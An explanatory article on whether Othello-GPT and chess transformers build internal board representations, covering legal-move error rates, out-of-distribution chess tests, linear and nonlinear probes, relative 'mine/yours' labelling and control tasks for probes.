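# Board representations in Othello and chess transformers: probes, edits and what they show

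## The games, the models and the question

Othello-GPT is a small neural network that reads a list of moves from the board game Othello and outputs a probability for each possible next move. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained it only on such lists, with no board or rules in the data, yet the move it rates most probable is almost always legal. Researchers have since used small classifiers to read the current position from the network's internal numbers. They have also changed those numbers partway through a calculation and found that the predicted moves changed to match the altered position. Similar work exists on networks that read chess games.

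Researchers study these small models because of a dispute about large language models, which also learn by predicting the next item in a sequence. They disagree about whether such training can produce more than an elaborate record of which items tend to follow which. This is hard to settle with natural language because nobody can write down the complete situation a paragraph describes. In a board game, a short program can compute the exact state after every move, and researchers can compare that state with the network's internal activations square by square.

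### Othello

In Othello, two players, Black and White, take turns placing discs on an 8-by-8 board. Each disc is black on one side and white on the other. A square's name gives its column as a letter and its row as a number counted from the top. The game starts with four discs in the centre, black on E4 and D5 and white on D4 and E5.

In Othello, Black moves first. A player must place a disc so that one or more opposing discs lie in an unbroken straight line (horizontal, vertical or diagonal) between it and another disc of the player's own colour. The enclosed discs then flip to that colour. Under the United States Othello Association's *Tournament Rules*, a disc that encloses lines in several directions flips all of them. A player must move if a legal move exists and otherwise forfeits the turn. The game ends when neither player can move, and the player with more discs on the board wins.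 Once placed, a disc can change colour but never moves or leaves the board.

A written record of an Othello game lists the squares where the players placed discs, but not which discs were flipped. In the sample opening of the World Othello Federation's *Official rules for the game Othello*, Black plays C4, which encloses the white disc on D4 against the black disc on E4, and D4 turns black. White answers at C3, which encloses D4 on the diagonal from C3 to E5, and D4 turns white again. The record contains only "C4, C3", although D4 has changed colour twice.

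Knowing which squares each player chose is not enough either, because the order matters. Suppose Black plays C4 and then E6, and White plays C3 and C5 in one order or the other:

| Turn | White plays C3 first | White plays C5 first |
|---|---|---|
| 1, Black | C4; D4 turns black | C4; D4 turns black |
| 2, White | C3; D4 turns white | C5; D5 turns white |
| 3, Black | E6; E5 turns black | E6; D5 and E5 turn black |
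| 4, White | C5; C4 turns white | C3; C4 turns white |
| Colour of D4 afterwards | white | black |

In both games, the same players have placed discs on the same four squares, and the boards differ only at D4. Black can now play D3 on the first board, because the move encloses the white disc on D4 between D3 and D5, but not on the second, where D4 is black. Any system that reliably predicts legal moves must work through the move history to tell such cases apart.

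Li and colleagues point out that whether a square is occupied is a linear function of the input moves, because any square outside the centre is occupied if its name has appeared in the record. A disc's colour is harder to recover, since a later move several squares away can flip it. For this reason, the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda judges the board harder to compute in Othello than in chess in his post *Actually, Othello-GPT Has a Linear Emergent World Representation* (2023).

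### Othello-GPT

Othello-GPT is a transformer, the type of network on which current language models rest. Its vocabulary consists of 60 tokens, the units that it reads and predicts, one for each square on which a player can place a disc. The four centre squares are full from the start and have no token. D4, the square that decided the example above, therefore has no name in the network's input at all. (Li and colleagues also exchange the colours of the four starting discs, so that Black's possible first moves are C5, D6, E3 and F4 where the official set-up allows C4, D3, E6 and F5. Their game is a mirror image of the official one and plays identically.)

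The calculation begins with the *embedding*, a table that assigns each token a vector of 512 numbers. As in other GPT models, a second vector marks the token's place in the list. The result is the start of the *residual stream*, a running vector, one for each position in the list, to which every later part of the network adds its output. Eight layers follow, and each makes two additions:

- *Attention* carries information between positions. Each layer has eight attention heads. A head assigns weights to the current position and the earlier ones, mixes information from their vectors according to those weights, and adds the mixture to the current vector.
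- The *MLP layer* (multilayer perceptron) works on each position separately. It passes the vector through a layer of simple nonlinear units and adds the result.

In the notation of Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, slightly adapted, with $x_t^l$ for the residual stream at position $t$ on entering layer $l$:

$$x_t^{l,\mathrm{mid}} = x_t^l + \sum_{h=1}^{8} \mathrm{Att}_h^l(x_{\le t}^l)$$

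$$x_t^{l+1} = x_t^{l,\mathrm{mid}} + \mathrm{MLP}^l(x_t^{l,\mathrm{mid}})$$

An *activation* is the vector that the network computes at one layer for one position. After the last layer, a matrix converts the activation into 60 scores, called *logits*, and the softmax function turns these into probabilities that sum to one.

Attention at each move covers only that move and earlier ones, so a single run yields a prediction after every move. Nanda's post describes a full game of 60 moves as 59 inputs and 59 predictions, and counts a 61st token in the vocabulary for a passed turn. During training, an optimiser adjusts the network's weights to raise the probability of the move that came next. All weights, including the embedding, start at random values, so the network can learn that C4 is next to B4 only from how the two tokens occur in games.

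A conventional program would track a game by storing the board and updating it after each move, up to 60 times in succession. Othello-GPT can't do this, because a transformer processes all the moves in parallel through a fixed number of layers. Nanda and colleagues note that updating the board move by move would require as many layers as the longest game has moves, and Othello-GPT has only eight. If it computes the board, it must use another method.

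Li and colleagues trained separate copies of the network on two kinds of data. The *synthetic* set holds 20 million training games and 3,796,010 validation games, all made of random legal moves. Li and colleagues describe the games as a uniform sample of the leaves of the game tree, meaning completed games, while Nanda's post describes drawing a legal move uniformly at each turn. The two procedures would yield somewhat different mixtures of games, but neither involves strategy. With uniform draws, the best possible prediction gives every legal move the same probability and every illegal move zero, so training rewards the network only for identifying which moves are legal.

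The *championship* set is far smaller, with about 140,000 games by expert human players, 7,605 from one website and 132,921 from another. Li and colleagues split these at random, 80% for training and 20% for validation, which leaves roughly 112,000 training games, less than one for every 170 in the synthetic set. These players were trying to win, so a network that predicts their moves has to reproduce some of their judgement as well as the rules. Most of the later Othello research uses the network trained on synthetic games. Both networks differ from AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, which has the rules and the board built in and trains to win.

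### Chess models and the first tests of state tracking

Chess transformers have the same general design but read chess notation instead of Othello squares. In UCI notation (after the Universal Chess Interface), a move is written as a starting square followed by a destination, so f1b5 moves the piece on f1 to b5. Moves written this way name most of the squares they change, with exceptions such as the rook's move in castling, but they omit the kind of piece being moved. To find out that the piece on f1 is a bishop, a reader must trace that square back to the start of the game.

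Toshniwal, Wiseman and colleagues (2021) used this notation in *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking* to test directly whether transformers track the board. They trained transformers with 12 layers, 12 heads and 768 dimensions on 15,000, 50,000 or 200,000 recorded games, splitting each move into two tokens. They then prompted the network with the beginning of an unseen game and the starting square of the next move. After "e2e4 e7e5 g1f3 b8c6 d2d4 h7h6", the prompt "f1" calls for a destination for White's bishop, which can legally move to e2, d3, c4, b5 or a6. A prediction of g1 would suggest that the network does not represent the piece on f1 as a bishop, and a prediction of g2 would suggest that it does not represent the white pawn on that square.

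Toshniwal and colleagues next tested whether the model tracked where the pieces were. They had inserted letters for piece types at random into some of the training moves. This let them end a plain record with "N" at test time and check whether the next token named a square with a movable knight of the right colour.

The tests used 1,000 prompts of each kind, drawn from 51 to 100 moves into a game. With 200,000 training games, the top prediction was a correct starting square for the prompted piece type in 100% of cases when that type was actually moved next, and in 99.6% when the prompt gave another movable type. Accuracy was lower for destination squares. The network trained on plain notation predicted a legal destination in 97.7% of cases for the piece the player actually moved, and in 91.9% for another piece with a legal move. With 15,000 training games, these two figures fell to 74.0%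 and 65.5%.

On prompts about the piece that was actually moved in the game, increasing the training set from 15,000 to 200,000 games reduced the number of moves that the piece on the starting square could never make from 168 to 1. Moves through an obstructing piece fell only from 48 to 10, and moves that left the player's own king in check from 40 to 12. To avoid these last two errors, a player must combine the locations of several pieces. Toshniwal and colleagues suggest that the network may partly imitate the training games in these cases instead of applying a general procedure, which would also explain why it did worse on moves that the players had not chosen.

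Toshniwal and colleagues tested the network using only its output. They considered this an advantage because it needs no additional classifier whose own complexity might affect the result. However, correct answers show only that the network behaves much as if it tracked the pieces, and they did not examine what form any internal record of the board might take.

### Surface statistics or an internal board

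Li and colleagues asked whether networks of this kind merely memorise "surface statistics", a long list of correlations between tokens, or rely on an internal representation of the process that generates the sequences, which in Othello is the game being played. In this literature, a *world model* is an internal representation of the state of that process that the network uses to make its predictions.

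Li and colleagues connect the question to an older argument that learning from sequences alone is inherently limiting. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller had argued this on philosophical grounds, and William Merrill and colleagues on mathematical ones. The question also matters in practice, because a network that depends on correlations peculiar to its training data may fail on inputs unlike that data.

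A network could use surface statistics to exclude many illegal moves in Othello without representing the colour of any disc. No square appears twice in a game, corner squares tend to come late, and a new disc always lands next to an occupied square. These rules would not decide whether D3 is legal in the example above. A long enough list of exceptions might settle such cases in short openings, but the full game tree is far too large to memorise. The two answers are compatible, since a network could represent the board and still take shortcuts where they work.

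In *Do Large Language Models learn world models or just surface statistics?* (2023), an essay for the online magazine The Gradient, Kenneth Li explains the plan of the research with a thought experiment. Two friends play Othello and call out their moves while a crow sits outside the window, where it can't see the board. After many visits, the crow begins to call out moves of its own, nearly all of them legal. The friends can't tell from the calls how it does this. Then one of them finds birdseed on the windowsill, laid out like the current position, and rearranges it while the crow is distracted. The crow's next call is legal only in the rearranged position.

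Finding the seeds corresponds to a *probe*, a small classifier that researchers train to predict the content of a square from the activations of a network whose weights they hold fixed. Rearranging the seeds corresponds to an *edit*, in which researchers change the activations during a run but not the input moves, then compare the new predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The analogy is imperfect because anyone can see the seeds, but a probe has to be trained, and a powerful enough probe could recover the list of moves from the activations and compute the board itself.

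## Legal moves in games the model has not seen

### Error rates on held-out games

Li and colleagues first checked, after each move in the validation games, whether the next move Othello-GPT rated most probable was legal. The network had not seen these games in training. The version trained on random games chose an illegal move 0.01% of the time, and the version trained on championship games did so 5.17% of the time. For an untrained copy with random weights, the figure was 93.29%, so the architecture alone accounts for almost none of the accuracy.

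The gap between the two trained networks probably owes more to the amount of data than to the kind of play. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on portions of the same two data sets and tested each on held-out games of its own kind. The error rates for GPT-2, trained from scratch, were as follows:

| Training games | Random play | Championship play |
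|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 49.2% | 49.8% |
| 20,000 | 26.8% | 17.7% |
| 200,000 | 13.6% | n/a |
| 2 million | 10.4% | n/a |
| Full set | below 0.1% | 5.6% |

Models trained on the roughly 120,000 training games in the full championship set made fewer errors than models trained on 200,000 random games. Expert games may be easier to predict because they share openings and common patterns. All seven models had error rates below 0.1% on the full random set, and earlier training on ordinary text gave no consistent advantage. When Yuan and Søgaard had the models generate two moves at a time, however, the error rate on that set rose to between 2.8% and 5.5% for the models trained from scratch. That is far more than the one-move errors would add up to over two moves, and Yuan and Søgaard treat it as a limitation of testing one move at a time.

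Checking only the network's first choice is also a lenient test, because most positions offer several legal moves and the network needs to find only one. Toshniwal and colleagues used a stricter test on their chess network. If a piece had five legal destinations, for example, they counted how many of the network's five highest-rated squares were legal. The average was 85.6%, compared with 97.7% for the single highest-rated square. The network learned from human games, so it may give a legal but pointless move a low probability.

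Random games remove this ambiguity. Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026), in *MetaOthello*, trained a network of Othello-GPT's size on 20 million random Othello games and scored its whole distribution of predictions:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q)}{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, U)}$$

Here $P$ gives every legal move the same probability, $Q$ is the network's prediction, and $U$ spreads probability evenly over all 65 possible moves (64 squares and a pass). $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the second distribution departs from the first. A perfect prediction scores 1, a uniform guess scores 0, and the network averaged 0.995. In a position with eight legal moves, the denominator is $\ln(65/8) \approx 2.1$, so a network scoring 0.995 puts at most about 1% of its probability on illegal moves. In random Othello games, the network's predictions are therefore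 nearly perfect across the whole distribution, as well as for the top move.

An error rate of 0.01% still amounts to some 20,000 illegal predictions over the whole of Li and colleagues' validation set. Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, call a model *sound* if its chosen move is legal after every legal sequence. No sample of games can establish soundness, but a single counterexample refutes it, so they construct sequences designed to make a model fail instead of sampling ordinary games.

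### Removing a quarter of the game tree

Most predictions in the ordinary test, which uses held-out games, follow a sequence of moves that does not appear in the training games, because the games are played at random. Even if every turn offered just five choices, there would be about 49 million possible sequences of eleven moves, more than twice the number of training games. Memory could therefore plausibly explain high accuracy only for the first few moves, which every validation game shares with many training games.

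To remove this overlap, Li and colleagues prepared another training set of 20 million games, leaving out every game that opened with C5, one of Black's four possible first moves in their version of Othello. This removed a quarter of the game tree. A network trained on this set still had an error rate of only 0.02%. Li and colleagues describe the test sequences as unseen by the network. Even if the 0.02% were an average over all four openings, the error rate on C5 games could be at most about four times as high, or 0.08%.

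This result rules out recall of whole sequences as an explanation. If the network looked up the moves so far and reproduced a stored continuation, it would have none for any game beginning with C5. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026), which uses Othello-GPT as one of its cases, draws the same conclusion.

A new sequence of moves can still produce a board seen in training, because different move orders can lead to the same position. From Li and colleagues' starting position, the sequences C5, C6, D6 and D6, C6, C5 both leave black discs on C5, D4, D5, D6 and E5 and white discs on C6 and E4. Only the second sequence could occur in the truncated training set, but the two games have identical legal continuations from that point on. Li and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that some test boards may have occurred in training, but say they aimed to prevent memorisation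 of the network's input, which consists only of moves.

Predicting legal moves in unseen games is good evidence against memorisation, even if some positions in those games also occurred in training through a different sequence of moves. To benefit from that overlap, a network would have to treat the two sequences as equivalent, and doing so reliably is a large part of tracking the board. The overlap matters more for claims about generalisation to new positions, which this experiment does not test separately.

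The symmetry of the game also limits what the missing quarter can test. Reflecting the board in one diagonal moves C5 to E3, reflecting it in the other moves C5 to D6, and a half-turn moves C5 to F4. Every game that opens with C5 therefore has an exact counterpart under each of the other three openings. The network is given no information about these symmetries, so it would have to learn how the squares correspond before it could apply what it had learned from E3 games to C5 games.

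The games missing from training, those that open with C5, contain no new kind of situation. Discs flip along the same lines in the other games, and C5 is played later in some of them. A shortcut that relied on correlations among a few nearby moves could work equally well after a C5 opening. The experiment therefore does not show whether the network uses a representation of the board or a large set of such shortcuts.

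### Four senses of "unseen"

The word "unseen" can describe the list of moves or the resulting position, and a position can be unseen in more than one way:

- A *new sequence* is a list of moves that does not occur in the training games.
- A *new board* is a position that no training game passes through. As the C5 example shows, a new sequence can lead to a board that is not new.
- An *unfamiliar board* is one that legal play can produce but that differs in kind from the training positions. A chess position with three white queens is unfamiliar to a network whose training data never includes more than one.
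- An *unreachable board* is one that no sequence of legal moves from the standard starting position can produce.

Li and colleagues' tests include move sequences that were not in the training data. They probably include many new boards as well, but Li and colleagues did not count these. The games used to test the random-play network came from the same random process as most of its training data, so they were a familiar kind of game. Toshniwal and colleagues also made sure that the openings they used as prompts had not occurred in training, but this again guarantees only new sequences, not new boards.

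Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, tested a chess network on unusual and impossible positions. Walker and Lyons (2026), in *CHESS-WORLD-MODEL*, tested whether networks trained on human games could reconstruct the board in random games.

| Test | Input | Condition reached |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, held-out games | Moves | New sequences, probably many new boards |
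| Li and colleagues, truncated tree | Moves | New sequences from the first move |
| Toshniwal and colleagues | Moves | New sequences |
| Walker and Lyons, human games | Moves | New sequences and new boards, with separate results |
| Walker and Lyons, random games | Moves | Unfamiliar boards |
| Mészáros and colleagues | Board | Unfamiliar and unreachable boards |

A legal sequence of moves always leads to a reachable board, so researchers have to edit the activations of a network that takes moves as input to study how it would respond to an unreachable board. If a network takes the board itself as input, they can give it the unreachable position directly.

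### Chess rules on unusual boards

The network of Mészáros and colleagues is of this second type. Its input is a FEN string, a line of text that gives the piece on every square, the side to move, castling rights and a few counters. Since the network is given the position, the experiments test whether it can extrapolate the rules to strange positions, but not whether it can track a board through a game.

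Mészáros and colleagues trained the network, which has about 270 million parameters, with a method that Anian Ruoss and colleagues introduced in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024). The training data were about 525 million positions from games on the chess server Lichess, each labelled with the move that the chess engine Stockfish rated best. Mészáros and colleagues first removed about 2.5 million positions in which pawn promotion had given a player more pieces of one type than usual, or two bishops on squares of the same colour. The network chooses among 1,968 possible moves, about 30 of which are legal in an ordinary position, and the set-up does not restrict it to legal ones.

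Mészáros and colleagues then tested it on about 1,000 positions of each kind:

| Positions | Legal moves |
|---|---|
| Ordinary puzzles and ordinary game positions | 100% |
| Puzzles with extra pieces or same-coloured bishops | 99.6% |
| Game positions with extra pieces | 97.2% |
| Game positions with same-coloured bishops | 97.6% |
| Starting positions from Chess960 | 96.45% |
| Other shuffled starting positions | 97.0% |
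| Kings with 2–4 white rooks and 3–15 white knights | 90.2% |

Chess960 is a variant that shuffles the pieces behind the pawns at the start. Almost none of these arrangements can arise in standard chess, because the bishops, queen and king cannot leave the back rank while all the pawns are on their starting squares. Many positions with rooks and knights are also unreachable, because a player can have at most ten knights, even after promoting all eight pawns.

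The result for Chess960 starting positions is weaker evidence than it appears. Mészáros and colleagues list the network's choices on the 959 boards, and 851 of its 925 legal moves were pawn moves. A pawn can make its first move whatever stands behind it, so the network could have chosen most of these moves without taking account of the shuffled pieces. The positions with rooks and knights are a harder test because White has no pawns, and the network still moved legally in nine out of ten.

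In complete games, the network's moves were legal 99.92% of the time in standard chess and 99.36% in Chess960. In Horde, a variant in which White has 36 pawns and no king, 95.96% of its moves were legal. The rate was slightly higher when it played the black pieces (97.18%) than when it played White's pawns (94.74%).

All four illegal moves on the unusual puzzles involved a pinned piece, one that cannot move without exposing its own king to capture. Toshniwal and colleagues had found that moves leaving the king in check were among the errors that persisted as training data increased. Their network might have lost track of a piece or failed to apply the rule. Only the second explanation is possible for the network that is given the board, so at least some errors of this type can occur without a tracking failure.

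The rules of piece movement also transferred to new boards much more fully than strategy did. The network matched Stockfish's first choice on 56.3% of ordinary game positions but on only 2.0% of the positions with rooks and knights. In a tournament against five weakened versions of Stockfish, it finished third in standard chess and fifth in Chess960. It came last in Horde, where its opponents came from a related engine built for chess variants. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* also reports a large drop for a smaller network of the same type, from a rating of 2054 in standard blitz chess to 1539 in Chess960 against other programs.

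### Reconstructing the board in random chess games

Walker and Lyons studied networks that receive only moves. Their benchmark uses 10 million human games from Lichess and requires a network to output the complete game state after every move. The state consists of 75 labels, one for each square and eleven for the side to move, castling rights, en passant captures and two move counters. A prediction counts as correct only if all 75 labels are right.

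Walker and Lyons trained these networks directly on the board states, whereas Othello-GPT learned only to predict the next move. Their results show how well a network can compute the board from moves when it is trained to do so, but not whether a board representation emerges from next-move prediction alone.

Walker and Lyons compared a transformer with several recurrent networks, which update a stored state after each move. They tested all of them on human games from a later month and on games of random legal moves. Random games last much longer, about 328 moves on average against 69 (counting each player's moves separately), so Walker and Lyons also cut the random games to match the human lengths. For the largest transformer, which has six layers and 37 million parameters, the results were:

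| Test games | States fully correct | Games without any error |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 99.96% | 99.61% |
| Random, cut to human lengths | 97.38% | 76.62% |
| Random, full length | 72.93% | 4.87% |

Walker and Lyons searched the training set for the move sequences and positions in the human test games. They found 17% of the sequences, each counted from the first move to some point in a game, and 23% of the positions, ignoring the move counters. The transformer was right 99.95% of the time on new sequences and equally often on new positions. New sequences and positions therefore caused it almost no difficulty, as long as the games were of a familiar kind.

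The six-layer network was less accurate on random games than on human games, even when the games were the same length. The random games combine moves differently and reach different positions, but every individual move in them also occurs in the training data, so unfamiliar tokens cannot explain the drop. Tests on human games can easily miss this problem. A smaller, four-layer transformer scored 99.86% on human games, only 0.1 percentage points below the six-layer network, but fell to 92.51% on random games of the same length.

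Most of the remaining loss of accuracy in the full-length games comes late in the game. When a state counted as correct only if every label was right, the six-layer transformer's accuracy was 99.99% over the first 20 moves, 89.75% between moves 80 and 100, and close to zero after move 400. This strict scoring makes the decline look worse than it is, since 96% of the individual labels were still correct between moves 400 and 420. Some of the errors were also in the move counters, not the pieces. Over all the full-length random games, the transformer got all 64 squares right in 81.25% of states and every label right in 72.93%.

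The recurrent networks also did worse on random games, so the difficulty is not limited to transformers. The best of them reached 99.03% at human lengths and 81.13% at full length.

Balogh and Jelasity provide a rough comparison for chess networks trained only to predict moves. A transformer trained on 16 million human games made an illegal move in 10.7% of its games against an opponent that chose legal moves at random.

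## Reading the board from activations with probes

A network could produce legal moves in several ways, and its output alone does not show which one it uses. Li and colleagues therefore looked for a representation of the board inside Othello-GPT. They ran the model on recorded games, stored the activation at each layer after each move, and used a short program to compute the true board at the same points. They then used the paired activations and boards as data for the probes.

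### Linear and nonlinear probes

For a single square, the linear probe multiplies the activation by a matrix $W$ with three rows, one each for black, white and empty:

$$p(x_t^l) = \mathrm{softmax}(W x_t^l)$$

Each row holds 512 weights, so each of the three scores is a weighted sum of the numbers in the activation. The probe outputs the most probable label. A linear probe can only add and subtract features, so the effect of one feature on a score can't depend on the value of another.

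The nonlinear probe can, because it has a hidden layer:

$$p(x_t^l) = \mathrm{softmax}(W_1\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_2 x_t^l))$$

Here $W_2$ produces $H$ intermediate numbers, the ReLU function sets the negative ones to zero, and $W_1$ converts the result into three scores. A larger $H$ lets the probe compute more complicated functions.

Training adjusts the matrices to minimise cross-entropy, which is high when the probe gives the correct label a low probability. Li and colleagues trained on 80% of their pairs of activations and square contents and measured errors on the other 20%. Because they split the pairs at random, positions from one game could be in both sets. This seems to have mattered little, since Nanda and colleagues later found nearly the same accuracy for nonlinear probes on 1,000 separate games.

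A probe's error rate should be compared with a baseline. Averaged over a game, about half the squares are empty, so a probe that always answered "empty" would be right about half the time. Li and colleagues also used a harder baseline, a probe trained on a copy of Othello-GPT with random weights. This copy has learned nothing about Othello, but each move still has its own embedding, and attention mixes the embeddings of earlier moves into the current activation. A probe can therefore recover some information about which squares the players have used. Only accuracy above this baseline is evidence that training produced a representation of the board.

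### Results with absolute labels

Li and colleagues used absolute labelling, in which each square is black, white or empty. Their error rates, in per cent of squares, were as follows:

| Layer | Linear, random weights | Linear, championship games | Linear, synthetic games | Nonlinear, random weights | Nonlinear, championship games | Nonlinear, synthetic games |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26.7 | 24.2 | 21.9 | 25.5 | 12.8 | 11.3 |
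| 2 | 27.1 | 23.8 | 20.5 | 25.4 | 10.3 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 27.6 | 23.7 | 20.4 | 25.5 | 9.5 | 4.8 |
| 4 | 28.0 | 23.6 | 20.6 | 25.8 | 9.4 | 3.4 |
| 5 | 28.3 | 23.6 | 21.1 | 26.0 | 9.8 | 2.4 |
| 6 | 28.5 | 23.7 | 21.6 | 26.2 | 10.5 | 1.8 |
| 7 | 28.7 | 23.8 | 22.2 | 26.2 | 11.4 | 1.7 |
| 8 | 28.9 | 24.3 | 23.1 | 26.4 | 12.4 | 4.6 |

The linear probes' error never fell below 20% and was only slightly lower on the trained networks than on the random one. The nonlinear probes' error fell to 1.7% at layer 7 of the network trained on synthetic games, compared with 26.2% at the same layer of the random network. Li and colleagues repeated the experiment 100 times with different random seeds and found standard deviations of at most 0.1 percentage points, so chance does not explain these differences. They concluded that Othello-GPT represents the board, but not in a simple linear form.

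The error on the synthetic network falls steadily up to layer 7, which suggests that successive layers refine the representation. It then rises to 4.6% after layer 8, probably because the network converts that activation directly into move scores and no longer needs the board. The championship network was trained on far fewer games and makes more illegal moves. Its board is also harder to read, with a lowest error of 9.4%.

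Accuracy per square can make a probe look better than it is, because an error rate of 1.7% over 64 squares still means about one wrong square per board on average. Li and colleagues also found that probes with a moderate number of hidden units were most accurate on squares that had changed some time ago, and less accurate on squares that had changed very recently or had stayed the same for a long time. They interpret this as a delay before the network updates a square, followed later by some forgetting.

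### Mine and yours

The failure of linear probes puzzled Nanda, in *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, because he expected networks to store features as directions that a linear probe can find. He thought the network might represent the board nonlinearly, or it might have a linear representation of some simpler property from which the nonlinear probe worked out the colours. By his account, Chris Olah, another interpretability researcher, had predicted the linear representation, while Martin Wattenberg, one of the original researchers, had expected the nonlinear one.

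Nanda found the answer by examining individual units in the MLP layers. Some were active only on odd moves in some games and only on even moves in others. On odd turns, one unit in layer 5 seemed to respond to a white disc on one particular square and a black disc on another. On even turns, it seemed to respond to the same two squares with the colours swapped. The two conditions are the same if the discs are described by owner, with one belonging to the player about to move and the other to the opponent.

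This suggested relative labelling, in which each square is "mine", "yours" or "empty" from the viewpoint of the player to move. Black's legal moves become White's if every disc changes colour, so a network that uses relative labels can apply one set of rules to predict moves on every turn.

Nanda first trained separate linear probes for odd and even turns, keeping the labels black and white. Both were highly accurate in the middle of the game, where he tested them. Each also worked fairly well on the other player's turns once he swapped its black and white answers, and the directions the two probes used to distinguish black from white were nearly opposite. A direction that indicated black on one turn therefore indicated white on the next, as it would if it encoded "mine".

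Nanda and colleagues then trained a single linear probe per layer on all turns, with relative labels. They had up to 3.5 million games for training, although the probes converged after about 100,000 samples, and they tested them on the 1,000 separate games. The best accuracies at any layer were:

| Method | Labels | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Most common content of each square at each turn | Absolute | 61.8% |
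| Linear probe | Absolute | 75.0% |
| Nonlinear probe | Absolute | 98.7% |
| Linear probe | Relative | 99.6% |

With the right labels, the simpler probe was also more accurate. An accuracy of 99.6% means about one wrong square in every four boards. Nanda and colleagues found that most of the errors came near the end of the game.

The relative probe scored 90.9% at the first point measured and 98.3% at the fourth. The first point is probably the activation after layer 1, although Nanda and colleagues label it the start of the residual stream. At the start of the stream, the activation contains only the latest move and its place in the move list, and their probe could distinguish empty from occupied squares there only 76.8% of the time. Choosing correctly among all three labels requires getting that distinction right, so a probe there would be unlikely to score 90.9%.

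Their random-network baseline is also hard to interpret. They report an accuracy of about 35%, but always answering "empty" would score roughly 50%, and a successfully trained probe should at least match that on any network. Li and colleagues' linear probes reached 71% to 73% on a random network. Those figures are therefore the safer baseline, and the relative probe still exceeds them by more than 26 percentage points.

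### Why the labels matter

A black disc that nobody flips for several turns stays black, but its relative label switches between "mine" and "yours" each time the turn passes to the other player. To recover the colour from the relative label, a probe must also account for whose turn it is.

Let $m$ be $+1$ if the disc belongs to the player to move and $-1$ if it belongs to the opponent. Let $s$ be $+1$ on odd turns, when Black moves, and $-1$ on even turns, when White moves. (A forfeited turn would reverse this pattern, so assume that there are none.) Let $c$ be $+1$ for black and $-1$ for white. Colour is then the product $c = m \times s$:

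| Turn | Disc | $s$ | $m$ | $c = m \times s$ | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odd, Black to move | Mine | $+1$ | $+1$ | $+1$ | Black |
| Odd, Black to move | Yours | $+1$ | $-1$ | $-1$ | White |
| Even, White to move | Mine | $-1$ | $+1$ | $-1$ | White |
| Even, White to move | Yours | $-1$ | $-1$ | $+1$ | Black |

This is an *exclusive-or*. The colour depends on whether the two inputs match, and neither input alone gives any information about it. Suppose a linear probe computes the score $am + bs + k$ and predicts "black" when the score is positive and "white" when it is negative. The scores for the two black rows, $a + b + k$ and $-a - b + k$, must both be positive. They sum to $2k$, so $k$ must be positive. The scores for the two white rows also sum to $2k$, but both must be negative, so $k$ must be negative. No linear probe can therefore classify all four rows correctly.

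A linear rule could still get three of the four rows right, but training with cross-entropy does not produce one. If the four rows are equally common, cross-entropy is lowest when every weight is zero, and the probe then gives black and white a probability of one half each in every row.

This accounts for the observed 75%. Whether a square is empty does not depend on whose turn it is, so a linear probe can read it under either labelling. If half the squares are empty and the probe gets all of them right, and it guesses the colour of the other half, its accuracy is

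$$0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.75$$

Li and colleagues' linear probes did slightly better on the synthetic network, with 77% to 80% accuracy. A probe can do a little better than guessing because, for example, the player who has just moved tends to have more discs on the board.

A probe with a hidden layer can read the colour of one square using only two hidden units, because the sum $\mathrm{ReLU}(m + s) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-m - s)$ equals 2 in both black rows and 0 in both white rows. Nanda suspects that the original nonlinear probes learned something similar. His separate probes for odd and even turns didn't need a hidden layer, because $s$ is constant within each set of turns, so colour depends only on $m$.

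Li and colleagues' measurements were therefore sound, but their linear probes did poorly because of the choice of labels. The remaining question is how much we learn about the network by calling its board representation linear, since a simple rule converts one description of a disc into the other.

### When the probe does the work

In Othello, the list of moves determines the board, so any activation that preserves the moves contains enough information to work out the position. Nanda warns that a sufficiently powerful probe could work out the position itself. High accuracy is therefore evidence that the model represents the board only if the probe is too weak to do so.

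The random network provides a partial check. If the two-layer probe could reconstruct the board from a mixture of move embeddings, it should have succeeded on the random network too, but its error there stayed near 26%. This check could not detect that the probe was probably computing an exclusive-or, because a random network does not provide the owner of each disc for the probe to combine with the turn. Such a baseline can rule out that a probe computes the whole board itself, but it cannot rule out that the probe computes the last step.

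Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, used a different check on probes that read parts of speech, such as noun or verb, from the activations of a language model called ELMo. They built a *control task* by randomly giving each word in the vocabulary one of the 45 part-of-speech labels and keeping that label wherever the word occurred. Because the labels are random, a probe can learn them only by recognising each word and memorising its label. The paper calls the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task *selectivity*.

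| Probe | Parts of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Nonlinear, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Nonlinear, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The two larger probes in this comparison are almost equally accurate on parts of speech, but the nonlinear one can also learn nearly all the arbitrary labels, so its accuracy there is weaker evidence about the network. Reducing the hidden layer to 10 units made memorisation harder and barely lowered accuracy on parts of speech.

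Control tasks can also reveal differences that comparing accuracy with an untrained network misses. Linear probes predicted parts of speech with 96.6% accuracy from ELMo's second layer and 96.3% from an untrained network applied to ELMo's word embeddings. But selectivity was 31.4 for the trained layer and 20.6 for the untrained network, which suggests that the probe on the untrained network relied more on word identity.

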